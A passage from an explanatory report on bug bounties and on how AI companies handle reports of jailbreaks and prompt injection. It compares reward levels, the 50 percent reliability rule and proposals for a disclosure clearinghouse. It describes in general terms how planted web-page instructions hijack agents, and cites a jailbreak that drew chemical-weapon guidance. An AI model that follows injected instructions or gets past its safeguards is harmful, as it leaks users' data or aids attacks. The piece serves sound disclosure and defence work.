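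HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, accepts that fixing has fallen behind but thinks human hunters matter more than before, mainly because they are independent of the AI models that write and review code (Sprague, 2026, *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*). She argues that a model tends to miss its own mistakes when it reviews code it wrote, and that if the whole industry relies on a few models, it shares their blind spots, which attackers can then look for. In her view, thousands of people with different ideas about how to attack a system protect against that. She told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that people are better at spotting flaws in how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse, but she would not predict how long that advantage will last.

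As evidence of demand, Sprague notes that researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne's bounties in the first half of 2026, over 25 percent more than a year earlier. But the number of reports also grew, and if March was typical of those six months, the average payment per submission fell by more than a quarter. That fits her forecast that routine findings will pay less. The payments also include work that hunters did with AI, so they don't measure what people contribute without it. Sign-ups also overstate how many people sell bugs. In 2019 Moussouris cited one platform where more than 300,000 hackers had signed up but 97.5 percent had never sold one.

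Sprague and Moussouris both want outsiders to find what an organization's own checks miss. They differ more on where the delays occur. Sprague says they come before the repair, in confirming bugs, judging the risk and deciding what to fix first. HackerOne sells help with those steps. Moussouris puts more weight on writing, testing and installing patches. Both stages were slow in Glasswing. Outside firms had reviewed 17 percent of the candidates by November, and maintainers had patched 12 percent of the bugs reported to them.

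HackerOne has moved close to Moussouris's position on the remedy. Rice advises companies that find the same type of flaw in dozens of places to change the underlying design once instead of patching each flaw separately. Moussouris had put that practice at the expert level of her maturity model, which HackerOne released in 2015.

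## What AI companies' bounties cover and leave out

OpenAI left flaws in its AI models' behavior out of its first bug bounty, giving as its reason that the causes of such flaws are harder to remove. The program opened on April 11, 2023, on the platform Bugcrowd, with rewards from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023). Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, reported that within about a day more than 500 people had signed up and hunters had found 14 vulnerabilities.

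OpenAI's bug bounty program covered conventional security flaws in ChatGPT and the company's other systems. It excluded jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and most other problems with a model's answers. OpenAI said on the program page, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, that safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It asked people to report these issues through a separate form so its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

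Hunters also had to keep their findings confidential unless OpenAI agreed to release them. Moussouris told TechTarget that this rule was "shortsighted" and served neither the public nor OpenAI. She said the best researchers refuse such terms, and that the public should hear about flaws OpenAI chooses not to fix, because they could still be dangerous.

### OpenAI's later programs

In March 2025, OpenAI announced in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) that it was raising its top security reward to $100,000. That August it began taking applications for a private contest that did pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets past a model's safeguards on many questions. The contest used ten questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for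 a newer model and five questions. Entrants had to apply or be invited, and a non-disclosure agreement covered all their prompts and findings.

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI launched a public safety bounty, which pays for reports of harmful model behavior and misuse that do not count as conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Much of it concerns agents, AI products that act for a user, for example by browsing the web. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. A report qualifies if the agent then does something harmful or leaks the user's data. The program also accepts reports of leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and of ways around its account bans.

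Jailbreaks are still out of scope. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This condition is close to the reason it gave in 2023 for the exclusion. According to SecurityWeek, the maximum reward is $7,500, which requires a report that describes a serious, consistently reproducible problem and recommends a remedy.

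OpenAI raised its security rewards again in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that critical flaws in core products now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The base limit for exceptional ones is still $100,000, but bonuses can raise the total to $172,000, about 23 times the safety program's maximum. Like Microsoft in 2013, OpenAI pays more for better reports, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug.

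### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks since 2024. It said in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it was targeting them because they could defeat safeguards consistently across many areas. The top reward rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 by June 2026, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) also gives $25,000 for 2025. The current program tests Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers", filters that screen for dangerous content. Participants need relevant experience and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

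In 2026 Anthropic added an unpaid program for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) attribute this openness to outside pressure, since a reported jailbreak had led the U.S. government to cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch.

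Anthropic asked Moussouris to examine the government's case in that dispute, and she concluded that the researchers' findings should never have triggered an export control, according to TechFinitive's *Don't panic, says Katie Moussouris*. She therefore knows more about the case than most outsiders, but is less detached from Anthropic than from its competitors.

Google pays for reports of AI flaws such as agents that take harmful actions, leaks of users' private data and theft of a model's parameters, but not for jailbreaks. It says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of those tools. A thumbs-down button gave no acknowledgment and no way to track the report. A form for reporting illegal content came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place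 to describe how a jailbreak worked.

The table compares the programs. The figures for Anthropic and Google are those in the June 2026 forum post.

| Program | Jailbreaks | Who can take part | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Excluded | Public | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Excluded | Public | $7,500 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 bio bounty | Universal ones, biology only | Accepted applicants and invited experts, under a non-disclosure agreement | $25,000 |
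| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | Universal ones, tested with biology questions | Accepted applicants and invited experts, under a non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | Those that help with cyberattacks | Public | None |
| Google AI bounty | Excluded | Public | $20,000 |

### Why a jailbreak is harder to fix than a software bug

When a hunter reports a flaw in a website, an engineer can usually reproduce the attack, fix the faulty code and rerun the attack to check the fix. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt may work once and fail the next time. The model also has no faulty line of code to correct. The company can retrain it, which may change its behavior elsewhere, or add a filter that checks requests and answers. Even if the reported prompt then fails, a reworded version may still work.

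In 2022, before it wrote the 2023 rules, OpenAI ran a contest for reports of problematic ChatGPT answers. It received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. OpenAI never published the entries, but Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* recounts one researcher's view that OpenAI's researchers learned nothing valuable from them. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's design and would have asked entrants for a set of examples pointing to one underlying problem. Rethink Priorities likewise expected single reports to be of little value, although many together could show which kinds of attack were easiest.

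Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that repairs must take so long. They say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. This is more plausible for filters than for retraining. Neither they nor Google's statement gives repair times.

A universal jailbreak is more like the exploitation techniques that Microsoft bought in 2013 than like an ordinary bug. An attacker can reuse it for many purposes, and a company that understands it may be able to block others like it. The contest rules also resemble Microsoft's, since they require an attack that works generally against a current model. The reasoning behind Moussouris's Microsoft program supports paying for universal jailbreaks even if a company won't pay for each prompt that produces one bad answer.

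### The 50 percent rule

OpenAI requires a prompt injection to work at least 50 percent of the time to qualify. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticizes this threshold as if it applied to every submission, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to prompt injection and the theft of data through it. The announcement also quotes a program rule that accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. An attack that works less than 50 percent of the time might still qualify, though OpenAI does not explain how the two rules fit together.

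The threshold matters because an attacker can try more than once. An attack that works one time in ten fails the 50 percent test, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With prompt injection, the attacker may not need to try the same person twice. If 1,000 users' agents read the same malicious page, the attack would hijack about 100 of them. In practice, attempts are not fully independent, because a company that notices the first few can block the rest.

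A threshold does make triage easier. If a real attack works half the time, OpenAI's staff have only a 3 percent chance of seeing it fail in all of five tests. If it works one time in ten, that chance is 59 percent, and they may wrongly reject the report. OpenAI could ask for the number of attempts and successes instead of setting a threshold, and weigh the success rate against the harm. Moussouris told TechFinitive that it is dangerous to filter out low-severity software bugs, because attackers can combine them. Filtering out unreliable attacks on agents could be dangerous for the same reason.

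### Was OpenAI right to exclude jailbreaks?

Moussouris's comment on OpenAI's 2023 program was about secrecy, not the exclusion of jailbreaks. What follows applies her principles to that exclusion, but it is not a position she has taken.

Moussouris's advice not to invite more reports than an organization can handle supports OpenAI's decision not to reward jailbreaks generally in 2023. Such a reward would probably have brought in thousands of variations on known problems that OpenAI couldn't fix quickly, much like paying for the same website flaw on fifty pages. The 2022 contest had already produced many entries but few lessons, and AI tools have since made it much easier to write reports in bulk.

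But she also expects every organization to have a clear way to receive reports, which her maturity model places at its basic level. A flaw can be just as dangerous when the company has no quick remedy. Her complaint to TechTarget was partly about flaws that OpenAI might leave unfixed, which would include many jailbreaks. OpenAI's later programs also weaken its 2023 reason. Prompt injections vary from one attempt to the next and are hard to eliminate, yet OpenAI now pays for reports of them. It has also paid for reports of universal jailbreaks, which suggests that at least some model flaws fit a bounty.

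Refusing to pay for jailbreaks is easier to defend than refusing to accept reports of them. In 2023 OpenAI didn't pay for jailbreaks, but it provided a form for reporting them. It is hard to tell whether anyone acted on those reports. In its policy on publishing vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) says it aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but the policy excludes jailbreaks and refers people to unnamed "dedicated channels". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that outside the private bounties there is nowhere safe to send a jailbreak that yields help with biological or chemical weapons. They have had to contact people they knew at the companies.

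Giving researchers an address for reports helps little if nobody answers. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model problems from its bounty and gives an email address for them instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model would give guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Clubhouse was also slow to answer Moussouris, but far less was at stake.

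Researchers can also lose legal protection when a bounty program excludes jailbreaks. Testing a model for harmful answers often breaks the company's terms of use, and the company's promise not to sue people who report security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies also have a legal reason to stay silent, because a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. They don't show that this concern has led any company to ignore a report. If it has, it is the kind of legal disincentive Moussouris warned the Senate about in 2018.

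### OpenAI on the maturity model

Public evidence, most of it from OpenAI itself, suggests that by Moussouris's maturity model the company is much better at handling conventional security flaws than jailbreaks.

In the organizational area, OpenAI has published policies and has teams that triage both bounties, which suggests support from its executives. Outsiders can't see the budget or the number of staff, or tell whether the internal process follows the ISO standards.

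OpenAI's security work goes well beyond its bounty. In 2025 it hired the security firm SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its systems. In November 2026 it announced another round of internal testing with a second firm, Cathedral. Its engineers also use the company's own models to find vulnerabilities and test fixes. Moussouris says bounties should supplement this kind of work, so "bug bounty Botox" would be an unfair description of OpenAI's security program. But the expert level calls for root-cause analysis, and these announcements don't show whether OpenAI does it.

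OpenAI communicates fairly well about security flaws. It credits researchers on request, agrees on a publication date once it has a fix, and lists some flaws in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. This answers part of Moussouris's 2023 objection to secrecy, but OpenAI's policy includes no similar promise about flaws that the company leaves unfixed. OpenAI also generally reserves CVE entries for software it distributes. Much of ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers instead, so many fixes may never appear in the catalog. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws that the company finds in other organizations' software.

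Writing about a breach at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, Moussouris also said in July 2026 that AI labs must be able to contain and monitor their models and tell affected parties when one escapes. OpenAI's policies on software vulnerabilities don't show whether the company could do these things.

Analytics is the hardest area to judge. OpenAI's 2023 and March 2026 bounty announcements did not give the rate of duplicate reports, the time OpenAI takes to fix a flaw after a valid report, or how often the same type of flaw returns. All three would be informative. Luta Security, for example, finds more duplicate reports where software is less mature or the company is slow to patch.

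OpenAI's cash bounties put it at the advanced level of incentives for security flaws, but it may not meet even the basic level for jailbreaks. That level requires a promise not to sue, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's protection for security researchers covers someone who tests for jailbreaks outside its private contests. Those contests also impose the kind of agreement that Moussouris rejects, since entrants give up the right to publish and only the first to succeed is sure of the full prize.

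### Few awards, little explanation

By June 2026 OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, which was also the minimum. If both figures are right, every award in those months was $250.

According to the post, the program began in July 2025, but OpenAI announced its public launch in March 2026. The six awards were therefore made over either about eleven months or less than about three. Either pace is slow compared with the 2023 program, in which hunters found 14 vulnerabilities on the first day, although that program covered systems that no one had previously paid the public to test.

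A low number of awards could mean that OpenAI's agents are hard to attack, which the post's author thinks is the most likely explanation. It could also mean that few people know about the program, or that OpenAI rejects reports it should pay for. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which, because the company doesn't publish which submissions it accepted or why. The author suggests publishing real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with enough detail removed to make them safe to share. That would also save time for bounty hunters, who now have to guess what counts as "material harm".

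Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise a similar problem with jailbreak bounties. Companies grade submissions themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and admitting that a universal jailbreak succeeded is embarrassing for them. Anthropic has begun to address this by publishing a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Proposals for an outside body

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to accept jailbreak reports all year, publish their grading criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert. They would keep non-disclosure agreements for full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also warn governments and other companies whose models have the same weakness. This is less openness than Moussouris asks for with ordinary software flaws, but the difference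 is justified because anyone who reads a working prompt can use it at once, with no technical skill.

They would eventually hand the work to an independent clearinghouse, which would check and grade each report, notify every affected company at once and give them a limited time to make repairs before publication. The companies would fund the rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish how long each took to fix its models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for AI companies, so he has firsthand knowledge of the problem, but he also works in the field that the clearinghouse would expand.

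The model for relaying reports of AI flaws is the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed vulnerability reports between researchers and software companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the center. The tool still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

A clearinghouse would make it harder for a company to ignore a report or keep it secret indefinitely. It would not give the company more people to make repairs, and repair is where open-source maintainers fell behind in Project Glasswing. When the White House launched a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in July 2026, Moussouris asked whether it would fix the process gaps that recent incidents had exposed. For jailbreaks, the published repair times would help answer that question by showing whether companies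 were fixing the flaws or only receiving more reports.
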